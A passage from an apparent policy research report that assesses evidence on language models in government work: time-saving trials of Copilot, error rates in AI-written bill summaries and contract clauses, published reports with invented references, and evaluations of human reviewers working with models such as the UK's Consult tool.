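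A tool that helps only at the start of a task can't save much overall. K4DD allows six days for a typical rapid review. If a researcher spends one of them on background reading and a chatbot halves that time, she saves about 8% of the total, even if she never has to check anything the chatbot wrote.

### Britain's 26 minutes a day

From the end of September to the end of December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The report doesn't say which language models Copilot used.

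The 26-minute figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial, in which users estimated their average daily saving by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts counted the top range as 60 minutes and every other answer as the middle of its range. Capping the top answers may have lowered the average slightly, but it can't correct for users who guessed too high.

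Only 7,115 of the 20,000 licence holders answered, and they seem to have been keener on Copilot than the rest. Of those who answered, 2% had never used it, while about 20% of all licence holders didn't use it in a typical month. If the people who didn't answer saved 10 minutes a day, an invented but plausible figure, the average across all licence holders would be about 16 minutes.

The Government Digital Service cautions readers to consider the figure alongside other research on what such time savings are worth. But the ministerial statement that announced the results, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), called the methodology "robust". The survey was large, but it still measured only respondents' guesses about the time they saved.

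The report also gives reasons to doubt that policy staff saved as much time as other staff. Policy teams found that Copilot handled nuance poorly, as well as sources that contained conflicting opinions. One policy official praised how well it extracted the main themes from documents, but found it weak on material that needs human judgement.

### A department that subtracted the wasted time

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences, and its own evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), comes closer to testing the break-even condition. For one week in November 2024, the department asked users to keep a diary of every task they did with Copilot, noting how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Analysts then adjusted these figures for outputs that nobody used and for tasks that users did only because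 they had Copilot.

Suppose an official spends 10 minutes producing a summary with Copilot and thinks it would have taken her 25 minutes to write herself. If she uses it, the analysts record a saving of 15 minutes. If she discards it, or would never have written one without Copilot, they record a loss of 10 minutes. The rule for extra summaries is strict, since they may be worth having, but it stops a department from counting new work as saved time.

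After these adjustments, most uses of Copilot still saved a little time, with the largest savings on written tasks. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. In the government-wide survey, by contrast, users reported saving 9 minutes on tasks such as scheduling. The diaries contain only 14 cases of scheduling, too few to settle whether Copilot saves time on it, but they show how counting failed attempts can erase an apparent saving.

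Copilot users made slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

The department found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had it. This is weak evidence against a gain, because the department asked only six such colleagues for their impressions, and they could easily have missed a small one. Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary, and they had to guess how long each task would have taken without Copilot. Of the roughly 1,400 uses they recorded, only 114 involved drafting a report or briefing. Meeting notes and emails were far more common, so the results are better evidence about general office work than about policy advice.

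### Australia's hour a day and the Treasury's 13 minutes

Australia ran its own Copilot trial in the first half of 2024, at a cost of more than A$1.2 million. Public servants reported saving about an hour a day, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day in large generative AI*. Switzer's *Do public servants work better with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that this estimate accounted for the time they spent checking the output for accuracy. This makes it closer to a real saving than a figure for drafting speed alone, but it still depends on users' guesses, and they may not have known how long colleagues or managers spent on corrections.

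The Digital Transformation Agency, which ran the trial, gave more than 5,765 licences to staff their agencies had nominated. After using Copilot, 69% of survey respondents agreed that it made them faster and 61% that it improved their work. They thought it saved the most time on summaries, searches and first drafts. Much of the checking in these tasks can fall to whoever receives the result.

The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers a 14-week trial that gave 218 staff access to Copilot from May to August 2024. They used it less than expected, and by the end only a quarter used it frequently. Many reported spending less time on basic tasks, but the consensus was that Copilot was not appropriate for more complex ones, mostly because of the product's limitations. Staff also thought other AI products worked better, so their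 verdict applies to Copilot in mid-2024 and not to language models in general.

The evaluation also calculated that Copilot would pay for itself if it saved a mid-level public servant about 13 minutes a week, according to Information Age's *Treasury releases Microsoft Copilot trial results*. British users estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, or 130 minutes a week. Even if they overestimated fivefold, they would still save twice the Australian threshold. Salaries and prices differ between the two countries, but probably not by enough to push the British saving below break-even.

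A department that counts only the user's time can also fall short of a low break-even threshold without noticing. If an analyst saves 20 minutes a week on her briefings but her manager spends an extra 10 minutes correcting them, the net saving is 10 minutes and the department loses money on the licence. The loss is larger if the manager's time costs more per minute, as it usually does.

### Why users' estimates can mislead

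An analyst estimating how much time a model saved her has to guess how long the work would have taken without it. She will probably remember the draft that appeared in ten seconds better than the 15 minutes she later spent looking for the source of one sentence. She may also base her guess on how long a draft takes her on a slow day. If her manager fixes a mistake without telling her, her estimate won't account for that time.

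Even when volunteers' time savings are real, they can be larger than their colleagues' would be. People who expect a tool to help them are more likely to ask for it, and they may have more of the work it does well. Agencies that nominate staff for a trial may likewise choose people who seem likely to benefit.

The Department for Business and Trade could test for this bias because it gave about 70% of its licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Volunteers were not more satisfied than the others by a statistically significant margin, which suggests that the bias may be smaller than one might fear. But the department compared satisfaction, not time saved, and could include only people who returned their diaries.

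In a trial with over 6,000 users in 60 organisations, people completed documents 12% faster with Copilot, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). At that rate, an official would have to spend more than three and a half hours a day on work that Copilot speeds up to save 26 minutes. Some officials do, but that is a high figure for an average.

### The trial that would help most

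Leigh and Wong (2024), in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, planned an experiment in which Australian public servants would each complete four fictional policy tasks, two with AI and two without, with 30 minutes per task. Senior public servants outside the study would grade the answers. Because everyone would work both with and without AI, a fast or careful participant wouldn't distort the comparison, as one could in the British evidence review.

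Leigh and Wong planned to finish their trial by the end of October 2024, but no results appear to have been published. Even if completed, a trial with only the planned 10 to 20 participants would have clearly shown only a large effect. Its main measure was quality, and with a limit of 30 minutes per task it couldn't have shown how long a difficult briefing takes to check and repair.

No timed trial in this section used a model from 2026. Newer models write better drafts, which reduces R, and officials discard fewer of them, which raises s. C may not fall much until checkers have good reason to trust the drafts. That may already have happened with finding literature. Avis and colleagues describe two tests by Haman and Školník. In 2023, the pair found that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed did not exist, and advised against using it for research. Two years later, they found that ChatGPT's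 Deep Research tool was very good at finding real and influential papers, and recommended it. A researcher no longer has to search for dozens of papers that don't exist, but she still has to read the real ones to find out whether they support her argument.

### What happened to the saved time

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. Among those who had used generative AI, most often ChatGPT, 79% thought it made them more productive. Two-thirds thought it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work. Only 29% said their employers now expected more of them.

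If most users were producing much more, we might expect more of them to feel that pressure. They may be spending the time on better work, or on things their managers don't count. They may also be saving less time than they think. The 29% figure also combines very different regional results. More than half of the South African users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other regions. Esnaashari and colleagues worry that employers will absorb the saved time by demanding more, but by early 2025 this had happened to few people in most of the places they studied.

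The survey isn't representative of policy staff. More than half of the respondents worked in education or health, only 8% worked in legislation and governance, and all of them had signed up to a website that pays people to take part in research.

Saved time raises productivity only if workers turn it into extra output that their employer can use. The European Central Bank makes this point about the wider workforce in a text republished in Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*. Workers who saved time with AI saved 7.7% of their hours, but only about half of workers saved any, so the gain for the whole economy is about 3.8%. Some of that gain will disappear if people spend the free time on less productive activities.

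In a government office, the time saved often comes in amounts too small to use. An official who saves 3 minutes on each of eight emails can't necessarily combine those 24 minutes to write half a page of advice. Managers can gain more from the saved time by changing who does what. Marsal and Perkowski estimate from a simulation that the Slovak central bank could raise its output by 7.3% if it reassigned tasks to take account of AI. A department shouldn't expect that gain if it gives everyone a licence but leaves their jobs unchanged.

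A count of documents misses some good uses of the time saved, such as an analyst questioning a weak assumption or phoning a landlord who knows about old wells. In the British survey, more than 70% of users agreed that Copilot left them more time for strategic work, but the Government Digital Service didn't measure how they used that time.

Staff could use some of the time saved to check the output. The Department for Business and Trade found that its staff checked Copilot's output inconsistently and that some noticed hallucinations. Some of the time they reported saving may therefore be time they should have spent looking for mistakes.

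## How often are AI drafts and summaries wrong, and in what ways?

How carefully an office needs to check a language model's output depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how easy they are to see. Results vary widely across published tests. In one, fewer than 3% of AI-written bill summaries were good enough for the US Congress's research service to publish. In another, the best models scored more than 4.6 out of 5 for explaining the reasons behind Romanian bills. Much of the gap comes from who graded the work and what they counted as a pass.

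### Five kinds of error

An invented source is the easiest error to expose, because anyone can search for the title without knowing the subject. In 2025 the Australian employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that credited a University of Sydney law professor with a book that doesn't exist.

Misquoted law takes longer to find. The Deloitte report also included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. The case was real, so a checker had to search the judgment for the words. Outdated law is even harder to find, because the quotation can match a genuine but old copy of the statute. Suppose the legislature changed the fictional Rented Homes Act last year, so that a "landlord" is now anyone who lets two or more homes. A model trained before the change may still write "three or more", and a checker with an old printed copy will confirm it.

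A checker has to know the rest of the statute to spot a wrong cross-reference or defined term. Suppose an Act defines "tenant" to include subtenants, and a model drafts a clause requiring landlords to send test results to "the renter". The clause would seem clear to an ordinary reader, but the Act doesn't define "renter", so a court might have to decide whether subtenants are entitled to the results. Software can flag a word that has no definition, but it helps less when the model uses a defined term in the wrong place.

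Omissions are hard to notice because every sentence on the page can be true. Columbia Journalism Review's *I tested how well AI tools work for journalism* describes a test of four tools on local government transcripts. The long AI summaries contained only about half the facts in the long human summaries, and more hallucinations than the short AI summaries. ChatGPT-4o did best. Each human summary took three to four hours, while the tools needed about a minute. A missing fact isn't always a mistake, since two good summaries can include different facts, but someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether an omission matters.

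When a model leaves something out of a legal text, it is often an exception. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a contract clause that limits a company's liability to the fees its customer has paid. The model left out the exceptions for fraud, breaches of confidentiality and intellectual property infringement.

A draft can also be legally sound and still not carry out the policy. The well-testing clause requires a landlord to "test the water from any private well once a year", but doesn't mention lead. A landlord who tests only for bacteria complies, as does one who finds lead and does nothing. Only a reader who knows why the minister wanted the law would notice the problem.

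The easiest errors to see, such as an invented book in a footnote, are often the least harmful. Removing them can make the other errors harder to find, because the document then looks as if someone has checked it thoroughly.

### Reports published with invented references

Deloitte was paid about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, found up to 20 errors in it. He became suspicious when the report cited a book by a colleague that he had never heard of and whose title didn't fit the colleague's field. In October 2025 the Australian government department that commissioned the report published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to refund its final payment. The department said the report's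 substance and recommendations had not changed.

The corrections made Rudge more worried. He told the Guardian that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim hadn't come from any particular source. If he is right, changing the references didn't fix the reasoning behind the claims.

In May 2025 a US commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on children's health with more than 500 references. Reporters at NOTUS, a Washington news site, looked them up and found seven that didn't seem to exist. An epidemiologist named as the author of one of these papers told NOTUS she hadn't written it. The Washington Post then noticed that some web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's tools leave in citations. This suggests that someone used ChatGPT, but doesn't show which version.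 The White House blamed formatting problems, and a corrected version soon replaced the report online.

CBC News found at least 15 references to sources that don't exist in a ten-year education plan that the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released in August 2025. One was to a film made up as an example in a university guide to formatting references. It isn't certain that a language model was responsible, but language models predict likely text and could easily reproduce a sample citation as if it were real.

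In all three cases, people outside the government found the faults after publication. They noticed a title that couldn't be right, looked up references, or asked the supposed authors whether they had written the work.

These cases can't provide an error rate, because nobody counts the accurate reports that officials and consultants write with a model. They also overrepresent errors that outsiders can easily see. A reporter can quickly confirm that a cited book doesn't exist, but has to read a real book to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

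### The Congressional Research Service test

Estimating an error rate requires choosing the documents first and then grading all of them. The Congressional Research Service did this with bill summaries. It has twelve analysts to write them, and House members alone introduced 10,564 bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, or about 880 per analyst.

The Congressional Research Service tested six models on about 1,000 bills, and its employees reviewed the resulting 3,000 summaries. Fewer than 3% met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. The service's director, Karen Donfried, presented the results at a House hearing on 25 June 2026. Members of the committee were "stunned", according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026), and Representative Julie Johnson warned policymakers against a false sense of security about AI's accuracy.

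The models were probably older than Donfried's audience realised. FedScoop and Legis1, a news outlet that covers Congress, both report that the service tested models for two years. But *Mix and Match*, an issue of First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, describes the models as products released over two years. It also reports that Donfried's written testimony places the tests in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended that September. That fits with Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024), which says the service was already working on five models in March 2024. If the written testimony is right, the tests ended more than 20 months before the hearing.

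The service used free versions of popular products. None of these accounts names them or explains how reviewers decided whether a summary passed.

In January 2024, Politico announced AI-written bill summaries for its subscribers. Robert Newlen, then the service's interim director, said the examples his staff reviewed "did not pass the test", FedScoop reported.

### What an all-or-nothing standard hides

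The 3% figure is the share of summaries that met all the service's standards for publication. The other 97% didn't necessarily contain false statements. Donfried explained that a bill summary has to describe how the bill would change the law, as well as what the bill does, so a model could report every clause correctly and still fail by not explaining the effect on an older statute.

A requirement for perfection also becomes much harder to meet as a text gets longer. If each statement is correct with probability *a* and mistakes are independent, the chance that a summary with *n* statements has no mistakes is:

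share of summaries without a mistake = *a*ⁿ

If mistakes were independent, a model that gets 84% of its statements right would write a perfect 20-statement summary only 3% of the time. At 95%, about 36% of its summaries would be perfect, and at 99%, about 82%. Mistakes aren't independent, and the service judged more than accuracy, so we can't use this calculation to work out how accurate its models were. But it does show that raising the share of correct statements by only 15 percentage points can raise the share of publishable summaries from 3% to 82%.

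The result also combines six products. They wrote an average of 500 summaries each, so if one product wrote all 90 that passed, its pass rate was about 18%. Newlen, by then acting Librarian of Congress, described the tests to lawmakers considering the Library's budget as "some models successful, some not", according to Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps, AI Ambitions*. Either most of the passes came from a few products, or he was using a looser standard of success than the service's reviewers.

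None of the accounts mentions a test of the analysts' own first drafts, which is a more serious gap. In the British comparison of two evidence reviews, the researcher who worked without AI spent 18 hours on revisions, so that first draft would presumably have failed an all-or-nothing test too. But people can also score higher than a model under the same marking scheme, as staff without GPT-4o did in the Irish central bank's data task. Without a test of the analysts' drafts, the 3% shows that analysts couldn't publish the models' summaries unedited, but not that the models wrote worse first drafts than people.

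The pass rate also doesn't measure how long the failed summaries would take to repair. If an analyst spends ten minutes checking each summary and discards every one that fails, she will need more than five hours to find one she can publish. But if most failures need only one new sentence, the same model might save her a lot of time.

Wilson's objection to demanding perfection is fair when the question is whether a model is useful at all, but less persuasive for Congress.gov, where readers may treat a summary as the official account of a bill.

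### What the service did next

Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that her staff had divided the work into steps because AI might not be able to produce a whole summary "out of the gate". One step is to identify the bills heading for a vote, so that analysts can summarise those first. According to First Branch Forecast, she described a plan for seven uses of AI in the process in her written testimony, and she expects current staff to produce significantly more summaries. She also wrote that the gains depend on funding for an AI platform in the 2027 fiscal year. If the Library of Congress gets that platform, she hopes to train a model on legislative data and try whole summaries again.

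Sorting bills is a sensible place to start because most mistakes do little harm. If the tool wrongly predicts that a bill will get a vote, an analyst summarises a bill that wasn't urgent. But sorting helps less with the bills at the back of the queue, and Donfried said the service mostly needs help with those.

First Branch Forecast argues that when software finds related bills, the service could publish the matches with a level of confidence and let readers judge them. The service could do the same with summaries of less urgent bills and label the ones that no analyst has checked.

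Some congressional offices already accept a lower standard for their own use. Representative Keith Self's staff built a tool that summarises newly introduced bills, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. They know that a model wrote the summaries, and they can open the bill if a summary looks odd.

The service also planned a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. It asked for another $1.6 million a year, partly to hire five data scientists and AI developers. Companies may replace the models behind these five AI products several times in a year. Unless the service publishes which model versions it tested and when, the new results will be as hard to interpret as the old ones.

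### Two studies with better results

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) tested six models on 15 Romanian legislative proposals. Each model received a description of each proposal and made five attempts at writing the official memorandum that explains the reasons for it, which produced 450 memoranda. Another language model then compared these with the real ones and scored them from 1 to 5.

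| Model | Overall closeness to the official memorandum | Coverage of its arguments | Agreement with its facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The scores look high partly because the judge was lenient and never gave less than 3. It also gave Llama 3.3 70B exactly 4 for its coverage of arguments in 97% of cases, which suggests that it barely distinguished between good and bad attempts. Longer memoranda tended to get higher scores. The three best models wrote roughly twice as much as the others, and the judge may have rewarded length as well as quality.

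High-scoring models also made serious mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest for overall closeness, but it often supported the right kind of argument with inaccurate details, such as invented article numbers, wrong dates or institutions that don't exist. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap" because the fluent legal style discourages readers from checking. They didn't test whether it has this effect on legislative staff.

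The models did best on proposals that implement EU directives or change procedures, where the average closeness score was 4.53. They did worst on unusual political proposals, such as one that reserved money for a particular religious institution and scored 3.93. A model can write a plausible reason for such a proposal without information about why its sponsors wanted it. These scores may understate the difference, because the judge used only a small part of its scale.

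Guessing the reasons for a law is also a different task from summarising it. The official memoranda were public, so the models might have seen some during training, which would make their scores too favourable. Fifteen proposals are too few to represent a whole legislature's work, even with five attempts at each.

The other favourable result comes from a test on an American defence bill. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* describes how Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick tried ChatGPT and Grok on the FoRGED Act, Senator Roger Wicker's proposal to overhaul how the Defense Department buys equipment. They asked the models to analyse earlier reforms, predict legal challenges, combine research and draft notes. An expert panel, which included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, often found the summaries and comparisons helpful.

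The panel thought the models were less persuasive than human drafters and understood less about the competing interests around the bill. The models also couldn't always explain what information they lacked, so the panel recommended prioritizing questions for which the models were likely to have enough.

The university's account doesn't give the model versions, the date of the test or the number of errors. The panel also had an easier question than the Congressional Research Service's reviewers, because notes can help a legislative aide even if she has to ignore several bad suggestions, while the service can't publish a summary with several bad sentences.

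### How the standard changes the result

Narayanan and Singh's contract study shows how much the pass mark matters, because it applies several possible standards to the same text. They had four small models (Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) write nearly 9,000 contract clauses. Three models then graded each clause from 1 (ready for use) to 5 (highly dangerous) on nine qualities, including legal soundness, completeness and clarity. A clause's final score was its worst score on any of the nine.

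A clause's worst score is more useful than its average to someone deciding whether to sign the contract, because the average can make a well-written clause with a serious legal fault look excellent. Lower scores are better, so a clause that gets a 1 for eight qualities and a 5 for legal soundness still averages about 1.4.

The next table shows the share of clauses that would pass under different standards.

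| Standard for a pass | Share of clauses that pass |
|---|---|
| Ready for use | 24% |
| At least generally safe | 41% |
| No worse than ambiguous or risky | 77% |
| Anything except highly dangerous | More than 99% |

Most of these AI-drafted clauses (76%) weren't ready for use, but almost none were highly dangerous. Results varied by model, with 43% of GPT-5.4 Nano's clauses ready for use compared with 9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's.

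These figures don't give an error rate for legislation. The prompts targeted 34 ways contract clauses can fail, so ordinary requests might lead to fewer faults. The graders were also models, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was among the models being tested. The study's design had people review only about a tenth of the clauses.

The Congressional Research Service's standard is closest to the first row of the table, and its graders worked for the organisation that would be responsible for the result. The Romanian study had a lenient judge and gave partial credit, so a memorandum with an invented article number could still score 4 out of 5. A bill summary with the same fault would almost certainly fail the Congressional Research Service's standard.

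Some of the gap probably reflects real progress, because the best models in the Romanian study came out after the 2024 fiscal year. Nobody can tell how much, because no one has graded the same models' work on the same bills both ways.

### Measuring the errors of current models

No published test seems to measure how well the leading models of late 2026 draft or summarise statutes. The contract study is recent but covers small models sold for cheap, high-volume work. An office will probably have to run its own test to find out how often a current model makes mistakes in the office's documents.

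A good test would mix the model's drafts with drafts by the office's staff and hide which was which. Graders who know the policy would record each fault, how serious it was and how long it took to fix. The office could then decide which faults matter for a particular use, instead of relying on a single pass rate.

The test would also have to be large, because serious mistakes become rarer as models improve. If graders check *n* documents and find no serious mistakes, the office can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100 summaries with no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be almost 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the office would need 3,000 summaries without a serious mistake, as many as the Congressional Research Service reviewed in its entire test.

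Graders can count only the mistakes they notice, so they will probably count invented sources more reliably than omissions or clauses that don't serve a policy's purpose. An office could estimate how many mistakes its graders miss by planting known faults in some of the drafts. If the graders find half of the planted omissions, the drafts probably contain about twice as many real omissions as the graders counted.

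## Does a person working with a model do better than either alone?

An office has a reason to keep a human reviewer if she improves a language model's output, regardless of who is accountable for the result. If she adds nothing, accountability is the only reason to keep her, and defenders of automation are right that removing her wouldn't lower quality. She could even make the output worse if the model is right in most of the cases where she overrules it.

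Most government trials can't show whether a person working with a model does better than either alone, because they compare staff who have a model with staff who don't, and don't test the model by itself. Suppose staff score 60 out of 100 without a model and 75 with one, but the model's unedited answers would have scored 80. The trial would show that the model raised the staff's score by 15 points, but would miss that the staff lowered the model's score by 5.

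### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose an official and a model both answer the same yes-or-no question about thousands of consultation responses, such as whether the writer mentions cost. The model is right with probability *m* and the official with probability *h*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the official decides whose answer to use. The pair beats the model alone only if she decides correctly in more than this share of the disagreements:

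*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

If a model is right 80% of the time and an official 70%, she has to settle more than 63% of their disagreements correctly for the two together to do better than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, she has to settle more than 89% correctly. So as the model improves, she may stop adding anything even if she is just as careful as before.

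*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better by itself.

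In one of the experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. In another, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Across the experiments, pairs tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust an AI's answer.

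The type of task mattered too. Pairs showed a performance loss on decisions, such as choosing a category, and did significantly better on creative tasks, such as writing text. A writer can keep one of the model's paragraphs and rewrite the next, while someone choosing between two categories has to accept or reject the model's answer. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the average gain on those tasks was small enough to be due to chance. Many of the experiments also used AI systems much older and weaker than today's language models, so the averages are a poor guide to what a reviewer would add in late 2026.

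### A trial with unemployment claims

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few government trials that tested the model by itself as well. The researchers worked with Colorado's labour department, whose adjudicators decide whether people who have left a job can receive unemployment benefits. Adjudicators often have to send follow-up questions to the claimant or the former employer. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, to suggest what to ask about and then draft the questions.

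Eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 old claims. They worked with the tool one week and without it the next, and the researchers randomly chose who started with it. Six senior or quality assurance staff then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the model's unedited draft or the questionnaire the department had originally sent.

The tool reduced the average drafting time by four seconds, which could easily be chance. The raters liked assisted and unassisted questionnaires about equally, so adjudicators working with the model did no better than adjudicators alone. But the raters strongly preferred the assisted questionnaires to the model's own, so the adjudicators improved its output. The adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it.

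All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, although only half thought it saved time. The tool had no measurable average benefit, but an agency that relied on the adjudicators' opinions would have bought it.

A comparison with past work alone would also have been misleading, because it would have seemed to favor automation. Raters preferred the model's unedited drafts to the department's old questionnaires in 54% of comparisons and the old ones in 31%, though with 90 comparisons the difference could be chance. But they also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the old ones, by 56% to 26%. Those adjudicators may have been better than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew about the trial. In a department with a large backlog, the model's unedited drafts might still be better than what tired people send.

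Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. They wrote much better questionnaires with it, and caught up with colleagues who otherwise did better than them. Magesh and colleagues think the tool may be most useful for making adjudicators' work more consistent. Two people are too few to establish that, but the result fits the idea that a model helps most where the person would otherwise do worse.

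This work differs from policy analysis in ways that affect the result. An adjudicator applies existing rules to one person's case, and the department had enough similar cases to give the model 46,000 training examples. An expert can compare two questionnaires and say which she would send. An analyst who advises a minister on well testing has no archive of correct recommendations, and may not find out for years whether hers was good. The researchers also chose a small model because the claims data had to stay on the department's own systems. A leading model might have written better drafts and left the adjudicators less to improve.

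### How Consult sorts a consultation

The British government's Consult tool is closer to policy work. A public record, DSIT's *Consult*, published by the UK's science and technology department in May 2025, gives the model as GPT-4o and describes these steps:

1. The model adds background from the consultation document to each question.
2. It classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
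3. It reads the responses in batches and lists the themes in each batch.
4. It merges similar themes into a shorter list.
5. It rewrites the themes in neutral language, so that "tests cost too much" might become "cost of tests".
6. It assigns each response to any themes that fit, and gives a reason.

People can change the tool's output at two points. After the fifth step, the policy team can add, remove or reword themes. After the sixth, reviewers open a response in which the tool has already ticked the boxes for the themes it assigned, and they change any ticks they disagree with.

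The evaluations score the match between the tool and a reviewer with the F1 score. Suppose a tenant answers the well-testing consultation by writing that lead frightens her, that the test is expensive and that nobody nearby offers it. The tool assigns theme A (health) and theme B (cost), while the reviewer chooses A, B and C (availability). Both of the tool's themes are right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the reviewer's three themes, so its recall is 2/3. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

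F1 = 2 / (1/1 + 3/2) = 0.8

The evaluators calculate an F1 score for each response and average the scores. F1 gives credit for partial matches. Scoring only identical answers as correct would make this response a failure, even though the tool missed only one theme.

### What the evaluations found

The table shows four tests of Consult. "Identical" is the share of responses with exactly the same themes.

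| Test | Did people see the tool's themes first? | Tool and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past consultation, November 2024 | No | 62% identical | 62% to 73% identical |
| Cosmetic procedures in Scotland, March 2025 | Yes | 60% identical, F1 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water regulation, spring 2025 | Probably | 64% to 69% identical, F1 0.79 and 0.82 | 55% identical, F1 0.74 |
| Welfare reform, August 2025 | Yes | 73% identical, F1 0.816 | 65% identical, F1 0.710 |

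The Scottish test was the first on a live consultation. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report that six reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned to about 2,000 responses, at a median of 23 seconds per answer. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. For 14% of answers they added the label "Other", usually because they thought a theme was missing from the list. The reviewers used that label nearly 800 times and Consult only 47, so Consult was poor at detecting when an answer didn't fit the list.

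Makinson and colleagues call the rankings of themes "near-identical" before and after review. On the question they use to illustrate this, no theme moved by more than one place, but the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 answers for one and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. A minister who asked for the most common view would have received a different answer after review. On four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places.

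The water exercise was much larger. Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to an official review of the water industry in England and Wales, taking about two hours and costing £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. They can't have checked everything, because at the Scottish pace 22 hours is enough for only about 3,400 answers.

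The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, confirms that the evaluation used a sample. It also reports that more than 96% of the responses came through four campaigns, which mostly used surveys or a template. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. Consult therefore saved time on short, often similar answers, and we can't tell from the exercise how it would have handled a long submission.

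The largest evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covers a consultation on disability benefits and employment support. In it, 125 reviewers checked answers to 17 questions. First, two reviewers independently checked each of 1,000 answers per question. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and single reviewers checked another 70,738 answers. The median review took 19 seconds. At that speed, all the reviews would have taken about 550 hours, but they probably took longer because more than a fifth lasted over a minute.

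Single reviewers left 73% of the tool's answers unchanged. Their changes hardly affected the ranking of common themes, which moved by half a place on average, and only four of 140 themes moved more than two places. The reviewers used "None of the above" for just 4.5% of answers, so this list of themes seems to have been more complete than the Scottish one.

None of the reports on the three live tests names the model used. GPT-4o is a reasonable guess for the two tests from early 2025, but the welfare evaluation came later and may have used a newer model.

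### Seeing the tool's answer first

The Incubator for AI says Consult's themes matched reviewers' themes more closely than reviewers' themes matched each other, with F1 scores of 0.816 and 0.710 respectively, and concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process. The numbers are correct, but the comparison gives the tool an advantage.

Reviewers in the welfare study edited Consult's answers rather than starting from a blank form, so a reviewer who clicked "save" without reading would have given the tool a perfect score. Even careful reviewers may accept a doubtful theme that they would not have chosen themselves. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and it is closely related to automation bias.

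Editing also makes two reviewers appear to agree less with each other than with the tool. Suppose each leaves 73% of the tool's answers unchanged, and they choose which answers to change independently. Both will leave an answer unchanged only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Their overall agreement will be little higher, because they rarely make the same change to the same answer. Consult would therefore appear to agree with people more than they agree with each other, even if half its themes were wrong and nobody had noticed.

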